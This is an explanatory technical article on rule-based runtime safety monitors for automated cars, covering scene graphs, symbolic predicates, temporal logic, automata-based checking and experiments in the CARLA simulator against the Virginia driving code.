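# Symbolic safety predicates for autonomous systems: describing the scene and writing checkable rules

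## What a rule-based safety monitor does

A runtime monitor is software that checks whether a running system's behaviour satisfies stated rules. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) cites applications to cars, drones and robot arms. A rule-based monitor uses rules written in a formal language. When it raises an alarm, an engineer can look up which rule the system broke and which facts about the surroundings led to the alarm. But people have to write the rules, and other software has to supply the facts.

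For example, the Code of Virginia's *Following too closely* section forbids a driver to follow another vehicle "more closely than is reasonable and prudent", with due regard to the speed of both vehicles, the traffic and the condition of the highway. A human driver can follow this rule as written, but software needs more information to check it: which things on the road are vehicles, which of them is ahead in the same lane, how far away it is, and what distance counts as too close.

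### From sensors to a response

Suppose an automated car is driving behind a delivery van. The car that carries the monitor is usually called ego. Ego, the van, the lane and a pedestrian on the kerb are all entities, which are the things that rules can refer to.

Sensors first collect raw data: pixels from cameras, a cloud of measured points from a lidar (a laser scanner), and a speed from the speedometer. Perception software, today mostly trained neural networks, turns this data into detections, such as a van-sized box ahead, with its distance and speed. Another program then uses the detections to build the scene description, a symbolic record of one instant that lists the entities, their attributes and their relations. For the van, it might contain the entries "ego is in lane 1", "the van is in lane 1" and "the van is 8 metres ahead of ego". Many driving monitors store this record as a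 scene graph, with entities as nodes and relations as labelled edges.

A route planner could also use the software's description of the road. A safety monitor uses it to check rules, which combine predicates into requirements. A predicate is a named property or relation that is true or false of entities, such as "is too close to". The monitor evaluates the predicates on the scene description, checks the rules and issues a verdict, which can trigger a response.

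Toledo, Woodlief and colleagues, in *Correcting Autonomous Vehicle Behavior to Ensure Rule Compliance*, built the whole chain for cars in CARLA, a driving simulator. A network named UniAD takes images from several cameras and outputs three-dimensional boxes for objects and a segmentation of the lanes. A second program converts these into a bird's-eye view and then into a scene graph. Under their version of the Virginia rule, if anything is within 10 metres ahead of ego in the same lane, the acceleration command must lie between −1.00 and −0.25, so the car must brake. The statute gives no distance, so somebody had to choose the 10 metres. If the driving software commands +0.50 with the van 8 metres ahead, the monitor replaces the command with the nearest permitted value, −0.25. The monitor needs only the sensor inputs and the control outputs, not access to the driving software in between,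 so the researchers could attach it to three quite different driving systems.

Other responses include safety manoeuvres and a handover to the driver, which the German Aerospace Center (DLR) mentions on its page *Scenario-based Monitoring*. *Scene Flow Specifications* (Woodlief, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) points out that an operator can also collect violations across a fleet as evidence of how safely it drives, and that a monitor can prompt ego to take precautions when it detects another driver failing to yield. The paper also notes that a car in the opposing lane is already in danger when the monitor reports it. It suggests monitoring a stricter rule with a margin, such as a ban on coming within 25 centimetres of that lane.

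### Atoms, instantiation and traces

The expression tooClose(x, y) means "x is too close to y". The variables x and y stand for entities, and until they are filled in, the expression is neither true nor false. Replacing them with ego and a particular van gives an atom, tooClose(ego, van1), which is true or false in any given scene. Replacing a rule's variables with particular entities is called instantiation. It lets an engineer write the following-distance rule once and have the monitor apply it to every vehicle that appears.

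Following takes time, though, so a single scene cannot show it. The monitor therefore works on a trace, the sequence of scene descriptions over time. *Scene Flow Specifications* interprets the Virginia rule over pairs of consecutive scenes. Ego violates the rule if it is too close to the same vehicle in both scenes. The paper's test case is a lane change in which ego starts close behind a van, pulls out to overtake, and ends up close behind a car in the other lane.

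| | tooClose(ego, van1) | tooClose(ego, car1) | ego is too close to something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene 1 | true | false | true |
| Scene 2 | false | true | true |

Neither vehicle has two "true" entries in a row, so ego has followed nobody and the correct verdict is no violation. A monitor without instantiation records only whether ego is too close to something, as in the last column. It gets "true" twice and raises a false alarm. An earlier monitoring language from the same group had this weakness.

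The same written rule can require different lengths of time, because the interval between two consecutive scenes depends on how often the monitor runs. At ten scenes a second, ego "follows" the van after a tenth of a second, but this takes a full second at one scene a second, a rate at which Toledo and colleagues report some preliminary results.

The literature uses the word "grounding" for two unrelated operations. In logic and automated planning, grounding a rule means replacing its variables with particular entities. In robotics and computer vision, grounding a predicate means linking it to sensor data, so that software can determine from an image or a point cloud whether it is true. *Grounding Vision-Language Models in Driving Semantics* (2026) uses the word in this second sense. It kept a predicate in its driving vocabulary only if measurable or reconstructable evidence from the scene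 could settle whether the predicate was true. Calling the first operation "instantiation" and the second "perceptual grounding" avoids confusion.

One of the two operations is also much harder than the other. A few lines of code can write out tooClose(ego, y) for every vehicle y in a scene description, but they can't determine from pixels whether the van is 8 or 14 metres away. *The SGSM framework* (Woodlief, Toledo and colleagues, 2024) describes the mismatch between the terms of driving rules and the data from a car's sensors as a significant gap in assurance, which some related work bypasses by making assumptions about the data.

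### Rules about order and duration

Engineers usually write rules over a trace in a temporal logic, a formal language with operators for order and duration. Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic, the best-known of these languages, in 1977 as a way to verify computer programs. Four of its operators cover most of what a driving rule needs:

- Always: a condition holds in every scene. *Ego is always outside the opposing lane.*
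- Eventually: a condition holds in the present scene or some later one. *A car that has pulled out around an obstacle eventually returns to its own lane.*
- Next: a condition holds in the scene that comes directly after. *Ego is too close to the van, and in the next scene it is too close to the same van again.*
- Until: one condition holds in every scene before another becomes true. *The car that reached the stop sign second stays out of the junction until the car that got there first has left.*

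The standard "until" operator is stricter than the everyday word because it requires the awaited event to happen. If the car with right of way breaks down in the junction and never leaves, the formula is false even though the waiting car did nothing wrong. A weaker version of "until" drops this requirement, so choosing the wrong version changes the rule.

The rule against following too closely is a safety property, meaning a requirement that something bad never happens. Any violation occurs at an identifiable point in the trace, and good driving afterwards doesn't undo it. If ego tailgates the van in the third minute of a drive, the first three minutes are enough to show the violation. Safety properties suit monitoring so well because a finite trace can refute them.

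An hour of driving without a violation does not confirm the rule "ego never follows too closely", because ego may still tailgate another vehicle in the next minute. *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes (Bollig, 2026), therefore gives the monitor three verdicts: the rule holds, the rule fails, or the observations so far do not decide it. As long as ego has not broken the rule, the verdict is "not yet decided". The monitor can reach a definite verdict before a violation only if it also has a model of the system. In one of Bollig's examples, the model guarantees that no error can follow a certain signal, so the monitor can confirm "no error ever occurs" as soon as the signal appears.

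Requirements that something good eventually happens have the opposite problem. An overtaking car that has not yet returned to its lane may still do so later, and *Topological Run-time Monitoring for Complex Systems* (2019) notes that a finite trace cannot properly decide such a requirement. In practice, adding a deadline solves this. "Returns to its lane within 20 seconds" is a safety property, because the monitor can establish a violation once 20 seconds have passed without the car returning.

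Some monitors check one scene at a time instead of a trace. The monitor in *Abstract Scene Graphs* (Saxena, Westphal and Fränzle, 2025) searches the current scene graph for a pattern that describes a desired situation, such as ego braking at most 20 metres from a stationary obstacle in its lane. The output is true or false, and false counts as a violation. The published algorithm also returns false when it finds no matching set of entities at all, so an empty road and a failure to brake give the same result. Users of such a check therefore need another way to determine which pattern should be present at that moment.

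### Monitoring compared with testing and proof

A tester chooses inputs, runs the system on them and compares the result with what should have happened, without needing to know how the system works inside. A failed test establishes a fault, but a passed test establishes only that the system behaved properly in that situation. Covering enough situations is very hard for road vehicles. *Scene Flow Specifications* cites an estimate that current road-testing methods would take 11 billion miles to demonstrate human-level safety in terms of fatalities. All autonomous vehicles registered in California drove a combined 9 million miles in 2023, and at that rate the testing would take about 1,200 years.

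Proof before deployment aims to cover every possible run of the system. In model checking, the most automated form of such proof, an algorithm takes a formal model of the system and a rule and determines whether the rule holds in all of the model's executions. If it does not, the algorithm can produce a counterexample, a sequence of steps that leads to the violation. Proving that a rule holds is much stronger than passing any number of tests, but the proof applies only to the model. A model for a car would have to include the driving software, often a large neural network, as well as the road and the other people on it. Bollig warns that a model which represents unknown behaviour by allowing many possibilities may include executions that could never occur in reality, so a verdict reached before deployment can mislead.

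Monitoring checks only the run in progress, so it cannot show that all runs satisfy the rules. It checks the real system in whatever situation arises on the road, including situations that no tester thought of. It needs no model of the system, only the rules and a way to determine the atoms. The report *COST Action IC 1402 ArVI* (2019) describes a trade-off in which monitoring gives very precise information about the monitored run but has limited coverage. Monitoring can also be late, since a monitor without a safety margin in its rules detects a violation only when it occurs.

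In practice, these methods mostly complement each other. Engineers run monitors during tests to judge the outcome automatically, and Bollig describes analyzing a model in advance to construct the monitor that later runs online. Saxena (2025) argues in *Towards Runtime Monitoring of spatial system properties of Automated Driving Functions* that a car still needs monitoring when nobody can model its driving software exactly or enumerate its inputs.

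### A correct check on wrong atoms

Even if the rule captures exactly what the Virginia legislature meant and the checking program has no bugs, the verdict can be wrong, because the program checks the scene description rather than the road itself. If perception misses the van, tooClose(ego, van1) never becomes true and the monitor doesn't report the violation. If perception places a van from the next lane in ego's lane, the monitor reports tailgating that did not happen, and a monitor that controls the brakes slows the car unnecessarily. If the tracking software labels the same vehicle van1 in one scene and van2 in the next, no single vehicle is recorded as too close twice in a row, so the monitor can miss real tailgating.

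One atom in a rule can be right while another is wrong. Woodlief and colleagues describe a collision between a Cruise robotaxi and a fire truck on its way to an emergency. According to the company, the car identified the emergency vehicle almost immediately but had difficulty estimating its path, because the truck had moved into the oncoming lane to get around a red light. A rule about yielding to emergency vehicles depends on both the vehicle's identity and its path, and a monitor with the same information would have had reliable data only on its identity.

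Toledo and colleagues estimated the size of the effect by running the same monitor and rules with perfect scene graphs from the simulator and with graphs built from camera images. Each driving system drove ten routes five times. For Pylot, one of the three systems, the average driving score (route completion less penalties for infractions) was 68.96 without the monitor, 80.53 with perfect scene graphs and 75.38 with perceived ones. The other two systems showed the same order. Scores varied widely between runs, and the paper reports no significance test for the gap between perfect and perceived graphs, so the exact sizes deserve little weight. Pylot's red-light figures show the mechanism more clearly. Its average red-light infractions fell from 0.54 to 0.38 with perfect graphs but only to 0.52 with perceived ones. The researchers think the likely reason is that UniAD has trouble detecting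 traffic lights at a distance, and the monitor can't apply a red-light rule when the scene graph contains no red light.

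## From sensor data to a symbolic scene

UniAD probably lost the distant traffic lights at the first of several steps between the cameras and the scene graph. The later steps can fail even when the first succeeds, and each of them limits what a rule can refer to.

### From pixels to relations

In *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets*, Ramdhan, Dagenais and colleagues (2026) built such a chain to find particular situations, such as a car cutting in, among 850 recordings of real driving. The recordings are 15 seconds each and come from the public dataset Argoverse 2. A monitor in a moving car has to go through much the same steps.

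The process starts with detection and classification, which draw a box around each object in a camera image and assign it a category. The team used Detectron2, a network not specifically trained on driving data. It sometimes detected a single pickup truck as both a car and a truck, which put two vehicles in the scene description instead of one.

A box in an image has no depth, so the software must also estimate where each object is on the road. RoadScene2Vec, the open-source scene graph generator that the team started from, projects the image onto a bird's-eye view with a fixed calibration. This works only while the car is level, so the estimated positions become unreliable when a bump tips its nose up or down. Lidar avoids this problem by measuring distances directly.

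Tracking then links the boxes from one image to the next, so that van1 keeps its label. A Kalman filter predicts each box's next position, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the best overall pairing of predicted and detected boxes. Because links often broke, the tracker gave two or more labels to 34% of the objects that have a single label in the dataset.

Map matching places the entities in lanes. RoadScene2Vec assumes that every road has three lanes and that ego is in the middle one. Ramdhan and colleagues replaced this assumption with a high-definition map, a detailed digital record of the lanes, and put each entity in the lane that contains the centre of its box. A van with two wheels over the line therefore counts as in only one lane.

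Finally, the software computes relations from positions, headings and lanes. It usually converts distances into named ranges, but the same name can mean different distances in different set-ups. *SD4AS* (Toledo, 2025), a doctoral dissertation on driving rules and scene graphs, describes a RoadScene2Vec configuration in which "near" means 10 to 16 metres. Ramdhan and colleagues describe the same tool with "near" meaning 18 to 30 metres. Copying a rule about near pedestrians from one set-up to the other therefore changes which pedestrians the rule covers.

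Ramdhan and colleagues tested how much each kind of data contributes by searching for the same situations with increasingly rich scene graphs. They scored the results with F1, which is 1 if the software finds every instance and reports no false ones. For ego following another vehicle within 30 metres, F1 was 0.24 with camera data and tracking alone, 0.42 with positions and speeds from the dataset's annotations, and 0.61 with the map as well. For cut-ins from the right, it rose from 0.33 to 0.81 and then 0.86. Some of the improvement must come from shared data, because the reference answers were computed from the same annotations and maps. A car on the road has no annotations and would have to estimate positions and speeds itself.

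### Object lists, scene graphs and ontologies

An engineer could stop after tracking and give the monitor a list of objects with their categories, positions and sizes. This is enough for a rule about distance. Toledo compares several formats and argues that such a list, as detectors normally produce it, lacks attributes such as a light's colour and has no relations between objects. A scene graph includes both these attributes and the relations.

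An object list can provide much of the same information as a scene graph. It can include a colour field, and a program can compute "ahead of" or "within 10 metres" from positions whenever a rule needs it. But positions alone often can't determine relations such as which lane a traffic light controls, because a light above a junction may apply only to cars turning left. A graph can also lose information. If it records only that the van is "between 7 and 10 metres" away, no rule can test whether it is within 8 metres.

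Saxena and colleagues object that geometry-based monitors have to process sensor signals continuously before they can evaluate a predicate, and that they handle curved roads badly. A scene graph makes the rules simpler to write, but the program that generates the graph still has to do the geometry.

An ontology, which is a formal vocabulary of categories with logical statements about them, adds general knowledge such as "every ambulance is an emergency vehicle". A program called a reasoner combines this statement with the entry "van1 is an ambulance" and derives that van1 is an emergency vehicle, so a rule about yielding to emergency vehicles applies to it. A reasoner can also find contradictions, such as a light that the description lists as both red and green when the ontology does not allow both.

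| Form | Typical entry | What a rule can use directly | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object list | a van, 8 metres ahead, 2 metres wide | categories, positions, sizes | which light controls which lane |
| Scene graph | van1 is in lane1 | relations, and attributes such as "red" | general knowledge, such as that ambulances are emergency vehicles |
| Ontology-based description | every ambulance is an emergency vehicle | listed facts and whatever follows from them | distances and most other geometry |

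Work on scene graphs for driving has so far made little use of ontologies in this full sense. Ramdhan and colleagues use "ontology" to mean the list of categories and relations that a generator can produce. Saxena and colleagues plan to connect their list of object types to an automotive ontology in future work.

### The scene graph and its queries

Toledo defines a scene graph as a tuple SG = (V, E, kind, rel, att):

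- V is the set of vertices, one for each entity.
- E is the set of directed edges between vertices.
- kind gives the category of a vertex, such as car or lane.
- rel gives the relation on an edge, such as isIn.
- att gives the attribute values of a vertex or an edge, such as a speed or a colour.

Two entities can have several relations at once. For example, a van may be both in front of ego and within 10 metres of it. Saxena and colleagues therefore allow several edges between the same pair of vertices.

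Toledo, Woodlief and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying and Monitoring Safe Driving Properties with Scene Graphs*, introduced a framework for checking rules on such graphs, Scene Graph Safety Monitoring (SGSM). Its query language has three main operations, which all take a set of vertices and return another set:

- relSet(S, r) starts at the vertices in S, follows every edge labelled r forwards and returns the vertices at the other end.
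- relSetR(S, r) follows the edges backwards.
- filterByAttr(S, m, f) keeps the vertices in S whose attribute m passes the test f.

A query ends by counting the vertices in the result, which turns a set into true or false.

Suppose ego has followed the van into a junction. The graph has isIn edges from ego and van1 to lane1, from lane1 to road1, and from road1 to junction1. To find out which junction ego is in, the monitor follows isIn three times:

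1. relSet({ego}, isIn) = {lane1}
2. relSet({lane1}, isIn) = {road1}
3. relSet({road1}, isIn) = {junction1}

The atom atInter(ego, junction1) ("ego is at junction 1") is true if the last set has exactly one member in common with {junction1}. It does, so the atom is true. On an open stretch of road, road1 has no isIn edge to a junction, so the third step returns the empty set and the atom is false. The query also works if ego straddles two lanes. The first step then returns {lane1, lane2}, but both lanes are in road1, so the second step still returns {road1}.

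Going backwards answers a different question. The query relSetR({lane1}, isIn) returns everything in lane 1, here {ego, van1}, and removing ego leaves the van.

To evaluate the red-light atom, hasRed, one filter selects all traffic lights and another keeps the red ones. Following the controlsTrafficOf relation from the red lights gives the lanes that face them. If ego is in any of these lanes, hasRed is true.

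The results of these queries depend on how finely the graph divides the road. *Closing the Gap between Sensor Inputs and Driving Properties* (Woodlief, Toledo and colleagues) describes a scene graph generator for CARLA with an adjustable level of detail. Toledo explains that at the finest level, one four-way junction may become dozens of road segments. Ego can occupy several of them at once while crossing, so a query for "cars in ego's lane" may return cars that a human driver would place in a different lane.

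SGSM also adds ego's speed and the driving software's commands to the graph, so that rules can include conditions on steering or throttle. Toledo tested it in CARLA on three driving systems, InterFuser, TCP and LAV, with ten routes each. The nine rules came from the Virginia driving code, and three of them had three thresholds each, which made 15 versions. Of the 450 combinations of system, route and rule version, 188 contained a violation.

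Thirty of the violations in that total come from one rule, which forbids steering right in the rightmost lane outside junctions. All three systems broke it on all ten routes. The published definition counts any steering value above zero as steering right. A car has to steer right in a right-hand bend, so many of these violations are probably ordinary driving. The graphs came from the simulator's own data, so perception errors cannot explain the violations.

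In the same experiment, generating a graph and adding ego's data took 288 milliseconds on average, while evaluating all the rules took 67 milliseconds. Describing the scene took about four times as long as checking it, even though the monitor was given perfect data and didn't have to compute it. Toledo therefore ran the monitor twice a second.

### Abstract Scene Graphs

In SGSM, engineers write rules as text. Saxena and colleagues argue that this requires specialist knowledge, invites errors and makes rules hard to discuss with people outside the development team. In a paper published in November 2025, they propose drawing each rule as a graph instead. A drawing may well be easier to discuss, but they report no trial with people outside the team.

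An Abstract Scene Graph consists of a graph and a set of conditions. The nodes are placeholders, such as "some vehicle" or "some lane", and the edges are the relations that must hold between them. The conditions restrict attributes and distances. One of the paper's examples, a car leaving a parallel parking bay, has three phases, each with its own graph: standing in the bay, turning into the lane, and driving ahead in it. During the turn, ego must stay at least 15 metres from the next vehicle coming from behind.

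The monitor uses the VF2 algorithm to find the abstract graph's pattern in the current scene graph, which the paper calls the concrete graph. The matching part must include ego and have the same types of object in the same relations. The monitor then tests the conditions on the matched objects. During the turn, the scene satisfies the property if the van coming from behind is 18 metres away, but not if it is 12 metres away.

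The published algorithm assumes that at most one part of the scene matches, but in traffic several parts often will. Suppose one vehicle is 12 metres behind ego and another is 40 metres behind, both in the lane that ego is entering. Either can fill the abstract graph's placeholder for a vehicle other than ego, unless the graph singles out the nearer one. If the search returns the farther vehicle, the distance condition holds and the monitor misses the violation involving the nearer one.

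Saxena and colleagues acknowledge that the matching takes a lot of computation. The general problem, subgraph isomorphism, is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly as the graphs grow. They write that this limits the method's use at runtime and that a suitable alternative is needed.

It is less clear how much it matters for small drawings. With ego fixed, there are about 5 million ways to assign 49 other entities in a scene to the four other placeholders in an abstract graph. But a lane can't stand in for a vehicle. If the drawing needs one vehicle, two lanes and a road, and the scene has 30 vehicles, 6 lanes and 1 road, only 900 assignments remain before the search checks any relations. The paper gives no running times, and the researchers still plan to test efficiency on automotive hardware. An SGSM query avoids the search because the engineer has specified which edges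 to follow and in what order.

### Entities that leave view

If a lorry pulls in front of ego and hides the van, the van may disappear from the scene description, and the monitor can then no longer evaluate rules about it. SceneFlow, the language Woodlief and colleagues used to write the two-scene tailgating rule, therefore requires every entity in a scene graph to remain in all later ones as the same vertex. This applies even if something blocks the view, perception fails or the entity has driven away.

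When an entity goes out of sight but its vertex stays in the graph, the graph still has to keep some facts about it and drop others. SceneFlow keeps static relations and attributes, such as which lane can merge into which, and drops dynamic ones, such as the colour of a traffic light. Whoever implements the language has to decide which relations and attributes are static and which are dynamic.

If a fact that can change is classed as static, it goes out of date. Suppose a light is red when a lorry hides it, and then turns green. The graph still contains a red light, so the monitor reports a violation when the ego vehicle correctly drives on. If the light instead changes from green to red while hidden, the monitor misses the violation when the ego vehicle drives through. If positions were classed as static, the graph would still show a van in the ego vehicle's lane long after the van had turned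 off.

A static fact that is classed as dynamic disappears from the scene graph when the monitor may need it most. For example, if snow or a parked lorry hides the road markings, the graph loses the fact that the next lane carries oncoming traffic. If the ego vehicle then drifts into that lane, the query for opposing lanes returns nothing, and the monitor raises no alarm.

Some facts fit neither class well. Lane layout rarely changes, but a road crew can alter it with cones. A parked van may stay where it is for hours and then pull out. Giving each kind of fact its own expiry time would handle these cases better than two fixed classes, but choosing the times would be another judgement for the engineer.

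The published experiments provide little evidence of how well this works when an obstacle blocks the view. They used the CARLA generator, which includes everything within a chosen distance of ego, even a pedestrian completely hidden by a truck. The simulator also supplied each entity's identity, so a van kept its identity when it came back into view, whereas real tracking software would have to recognise it as the same van.

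### Missing facts and missing categories

When the lorry hides the traffic light, SceneFlow keeps the light but drops its colour. The search for red lights then returns the empty set, so hasRed is false, exactly as it would be at a green light. The monitor has no separate value for a light whose colour is unknown.

The closed-world assumption is that anything not listed is absent. It makes sense for a railway timetable because the railway company knows all its trains, so if the timetable shows no train at 9:15, there isn't one. A scene description isn't guaranteed to be complete, because it comes from sensors with a limited view.

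The resulting error can hide a violation, as when a red light is missed in Pylot, but it can also cause a false alarm. SGSM treats the atom "ego is in the rightmost lane" as true if the graph contains no lane to the right of ego's. If perception misses a lane that is there, the atom becomes true, and an ordinary lane change to the right sets off a false alarm under the steering rule.

Common ontology languages use the opposite, open-world assumption, under which an unlisted fact is unknown rather than false. This better reflects what the sensors can establish, but the monitor could never conclude from a list of vehicles alone that the lane ahead is clear, because the list might be missing one. It would need a positive entry such as "the sensors have an unobstructed view of the next 50 metres of the lane, and it is empty". Rules with unknown atoms also need other methods of evaluation, which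 a later section covers.

If the vocabulary has no word for a thing, no rule can mention it, however clearly it appears on camera. Unlike a fact hidden by the lorry, which may return when the lorry moves on, a missing category stays missing. Ramdhan and colleagues give the examples of a farm animal lying on the road, unsecured cargo on a truck, and a school bus with its stop sign extended. The US National Transportation Safety Board has already opened an investigation after a Waymo robotaxi passed a school bus that had stopped for children. A graph that contains only "bus" can't distinguish such a bus from any other. Ramdhan and colleagues added the missing attribute by asking a model that can interpret images about each video frame. The section on vision-language models returns to this approach.

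Engineers usually configure the generator to extract whatever the rules mention, such as stop signs. With real images, they are also limited by the available labels. Toledo built the DriST dataset to train and test models that generate scene graphs, combining 209,590 images from three driving datasets. One of the three had labels only for vehicles, people and bicycles, so DriST has just these three categories, along with six relations for position and distance. This vocabulary can't express the red-light rule because it has no traffic lights or lanes.

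Broad categories partly solve this problem. In one of Toledo's test drives, LAV turned too sharply and drove onto the median between two lanes. The graph had no "median", but the generator labels any place outside a defined lane as off-road, so the monitor still detected the violation. Saxena and colleagues have a general object type for static obstacles. A rule about keeping 5 metres away from such obstacles would cover a fallen mattress, if the detector finds it. However, a catch-all category can't support a rule that treats a cow differently from a cardboard box.

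Toledo found that SGSM's query language, combined with temporal logic, can fully express 87 of the 114 sections of the Virginia driving code that apply to automated vehicles. This count is based on the assumption that the scene graph contains every entity, attribute and relation needed for those sections. A monitor on a real car could check only the sections for which its perception software can supply that information.

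## How rules are checked as the scene changes

The monitor runs queries on a scene graph to determine which atoms are true in that scene. A rule about following another vehicle also depends on earlier scenes, but the monitor only has to store what those scenes imply for later ones, not the whole drive.

### From a formula to an automaton

A deterministic finite automaton can keep this record. It has a fixed number of states, is in exactly one of them at any moment, and moves to the next one according to the atoms in the latest scene.

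Take the rule "ego is never too close in two consecutive scenes". As a formula, it reads G ¬(tooClose ∧ X tooClose), where G means "always", X means "next", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". To find the states that the automaton needs, one can ask after each scene what the rest of the drive still has to satisfy. There are only three possible answers, and each becomes a state:

- Clear: ego was not too close in the latest scene, so the rest of the drive only has to satisfy the original rule.
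- Alert: ego was too close in the latest scene, so it must also not be too close in the next one.
- Violated: ego was too close twice in a row, and nothing it does later can change that.

The automaton starts in "clear" and stays there as long as tooClose is false. If tooClose becomes true, the automaton moves to "alert". If tooClose is false in the next scene, it returns to "clear", and if tooClose is still true, it moves to "violated". "Violated" is a trap state, which means the automaton can't leave it. The monitor reports a violation when the automaton enters this state. Until then, the verdict is "not yet decided".

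Woodlief and colleagues use the program LTLf2DFA to generate automata from the formulas when the monitor starts. During the drive, each automaton makes one transition per scene, so its processing time per scene doesn't grow as the drive goes on.

A rule with a deadline needs a countdown. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes one for a car that must start moving within 10 seconds once its light is green and nobody with priority is ahead. The monitor runs ten times a second, so its automaton has an idle state, 101 waiting states numbered from 100 down to 0, and a violated state. When the conditions hold and the car is standing, the automaton moves from idle to 100. It drops by one for every further tenth of a second without movement and returns to idle if the car moves. If it reaches 0 and the car still doesn't move, it enters the violated state. Only movement stops the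 countdown, so if a pedestrian steps in front of the car a second after the light turns green and stays there, the automaton reports a violation, although the car was right to wait.

### Keeping track of one vehicle

In the lane change described earlier, ego is too close to van1 in scene 1 and too close to car1 in scene 2. In the older SGSM encoding, a query counts the vertices in a set and returns only true or false, which loses the vehicle's identity. The sets {van1} and {car1} each have one member, so both become "true". The three-state automaton then reads "true" twice, moves from "clear" to "alert" to "violated", and raises a false alarm.

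An engineer could write a separate rule for each vehicle, but nobody knows before a drive which vehicles will appear. SceneFlow solves this with symbolic entities. A symbolic entity is a variable, here e, that the monitor binds to one vertex of the scene graph and keeps bound to it in all later scenes. The atom tooCloseTo(e) is true only if e itself is among the vehicles that ego is too close to:

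relSet({ego}, tooClose) ∩ {e} has at least one member.

The rule becomes ¬(tooCloseTo(e) ∧ X tooCloseTo(e)). It no longer needs "always", because the monitor starts new copies of the automaton in every scene, one for each entity that e could stand for. Each copy checks one vehicle over two scenes. If ego is not too close to that vehicle in the first scene, the copy moves to "cleared", a trap state from which it can never report a violation, and the monitor drops it. Otherwise the copy moves to "alert", then to "violated" if ego is still too close in the second scene or to "cleared" if it is not.

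| Scene | Copy | e stands for | tooCloseTo(e) | New state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | van1 | true | alert |
| 1 | 2 | car1 | false | cleared |
| 2 | 1 | van1 | false | cleared |
| 2 | 3 | van1 | false | cleared |
| 2 | 4 | car1 | true | alert |

No copy reaches "violated", so the false alarm is gone. Copy 4 is still active after scene 2. If ego is also too close to car1 in scene 3, copy 4 reports a violation, and the log records car1 as the vehicle that ego followed. The number of copies can grow quickly in busy traffic, which a later section covers.

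Rules about right of way need several symbolic entities. In the rule for stop signs, e1 is the vehicle that arrived first, e2 is the one that arrived second, and j is the junction. The first half of the formula matches two consecutive scenes: in the first, e1 is at j and e2 is not, and in the second, both are at j. This match marks e2's arrival, so the monitor starts one check per arrival instead of a new one in every scene where e2 waits. From the following scene on, e2 must stay at the edge of the junction until e1 has left.

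The formula uses the standard "until", which is false if e1 breaks down and never leaves. The monitor would still not report e2, because it reports only copies that enter the violated state, and e2's copy stays undecided as long as e2 keeps waiting. If e2 is still waiting at the end of the drive, the monitor discards the copy.

None of these rules mentions ego by name. Since e1 and e2 can stand for any two vehicles, the same formula also detects other drivers who take ego's turn.

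### Monitoring three driving systems

Woodlief and colleagues encoded eight rules from the Virginia driving code in 12 versions with different thresholds. They then reused the set-up of the SGSM experiment, with the same three driving systems in CARLA. The systems committed 45 violations across the 30 test executions.

| | Did not yield to the vehicle that arrived first | Left a junction in the wrong lane | Passed a bicycle within 7 metres |
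|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| LAV | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| InterFuser | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 34 | 9 | 2 |

The scene graphs came from the simulator's ground truth, so the experiment tests whether the language can express the rules and be used to find violations. It does not show whether a monitor using cameras would find the same violations.

The bicycle column counts violations of a distance much larger than the law requires. Virginia requires a gap of 3 feet, which the researchers implemented as 2 metres between the centres of the car and the bicycle. No system came that close, so they raised the distance to 7 metres to get some violations. Similarly, one version of the tailgating rule counts ego as following once it has been too close to the same vehicle for 2.5 seconds. No vehicle in the study broke this version, so they added one with a limit of half a second, which they call unreasonably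 strict, to show that the rule works.

The 34 failures to yield depend on when a vehicle counts as having arrived. In a separate test on recorded traffic scenarios, the monitor reported three other vehicles for not waiting their turn at a junction. All three had stopped several metres short of the stop line. By the rule's definition they had not arrived, so a vehicle that came later could get ahead of them in the order. A human observer might well have judged them to be in the right. Woodlief and colleagues don't report how many of the 34 violations have the same cause. The other vehicles in the simulation violated the same rule 69 times, about twice as many as the three systems together. The systems failed partly because their developers built them for a competition that did not score this rule.

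The monitor had half a second to check each scene. Running the rules one after another, it took up to 0.45 seconds in 95% of scenes and missed the deadline in 4.12%. The researchers also estimated the time for running the rules in parallel by timing each rule separately and taking the slowest. By that estimate, 95% of scenes took up to 0.21 seconds and 0.37% missed the deadline. The slowest scene still took 13.46 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h covers 187 metres.

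These times cover only checks for violations by ego and exclude building the scene graph. In Toledo's SGSM experiment, building the graph took another 288 milliseconds on average. Adding that to the 0.21 seconds would use almost all of the half second. Checking time also grows with the number of entities, so the monitor is most likely to be late in crowded scenes. If it stops at the deadline, it may miss violations. Woodlief and colleagues suggest checking the vehicles nearest the junction first.

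### Measuring the margin

An automaton detects a violation but doesn't show how close ego came to one beforehand. Signal temporal logic can show this. Its predicates compare measured quantities, such as distances and speeds, with thresholds, and its operators can have time limits. For each formula, it defines a number called the robustness, which is positive if the trace satisfies the rule and negative if the trace violates it.

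Suppose ego has to keep a gap of at least 10 metres, and the monitor measures 14, 11 and 9 metres in three scenes. Subtracting 10 from each gap gives margins of 4, 1 and −1. "Always" takes the minimum over all scenes so far, because one bad scene breaks the rule, so the robustness is 1 after the second scene and −1 after the third. An automaton would have output "satisfied" for both of the first two scenes, but the margins show that ego lost 3 of its 4 spare metres between them.

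The other operators follow the same logic:

- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values, since both conditions must hold.
- "Or" takes the larger one.
- "Eventually" takes the maximum over all scenes, since one good scene is enough. For the gaps above, the rule "the gap is eventually at least 10 metres" has a robustness of 4.

Taking the minimum discards much of the information about a drive. A drive in which the gap falls to 9 metres once has the same robustness as an hour spent 9 metres behind a lorry. The minimum also compares quantities with different units. If a rule limits both speed and distance, a margin of 4 metres counts as smaller than a margin of 5 km/h, but it would count as larger if the engineer measured distance in centimetres. Engineers therefore have to scale the quantities before using robustness as a general measure of danger.

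### What follows a verdict

The least intrusive response is to log the violation and deal with it after the drive. *FixDrive* (2025) describes a tool that finds the moments of the near miss and the violation in the record, then gives pictures of both to a GPT-4 model. The model writes a short script that changes the route-planning software's settings so that the car handles similar situations better.

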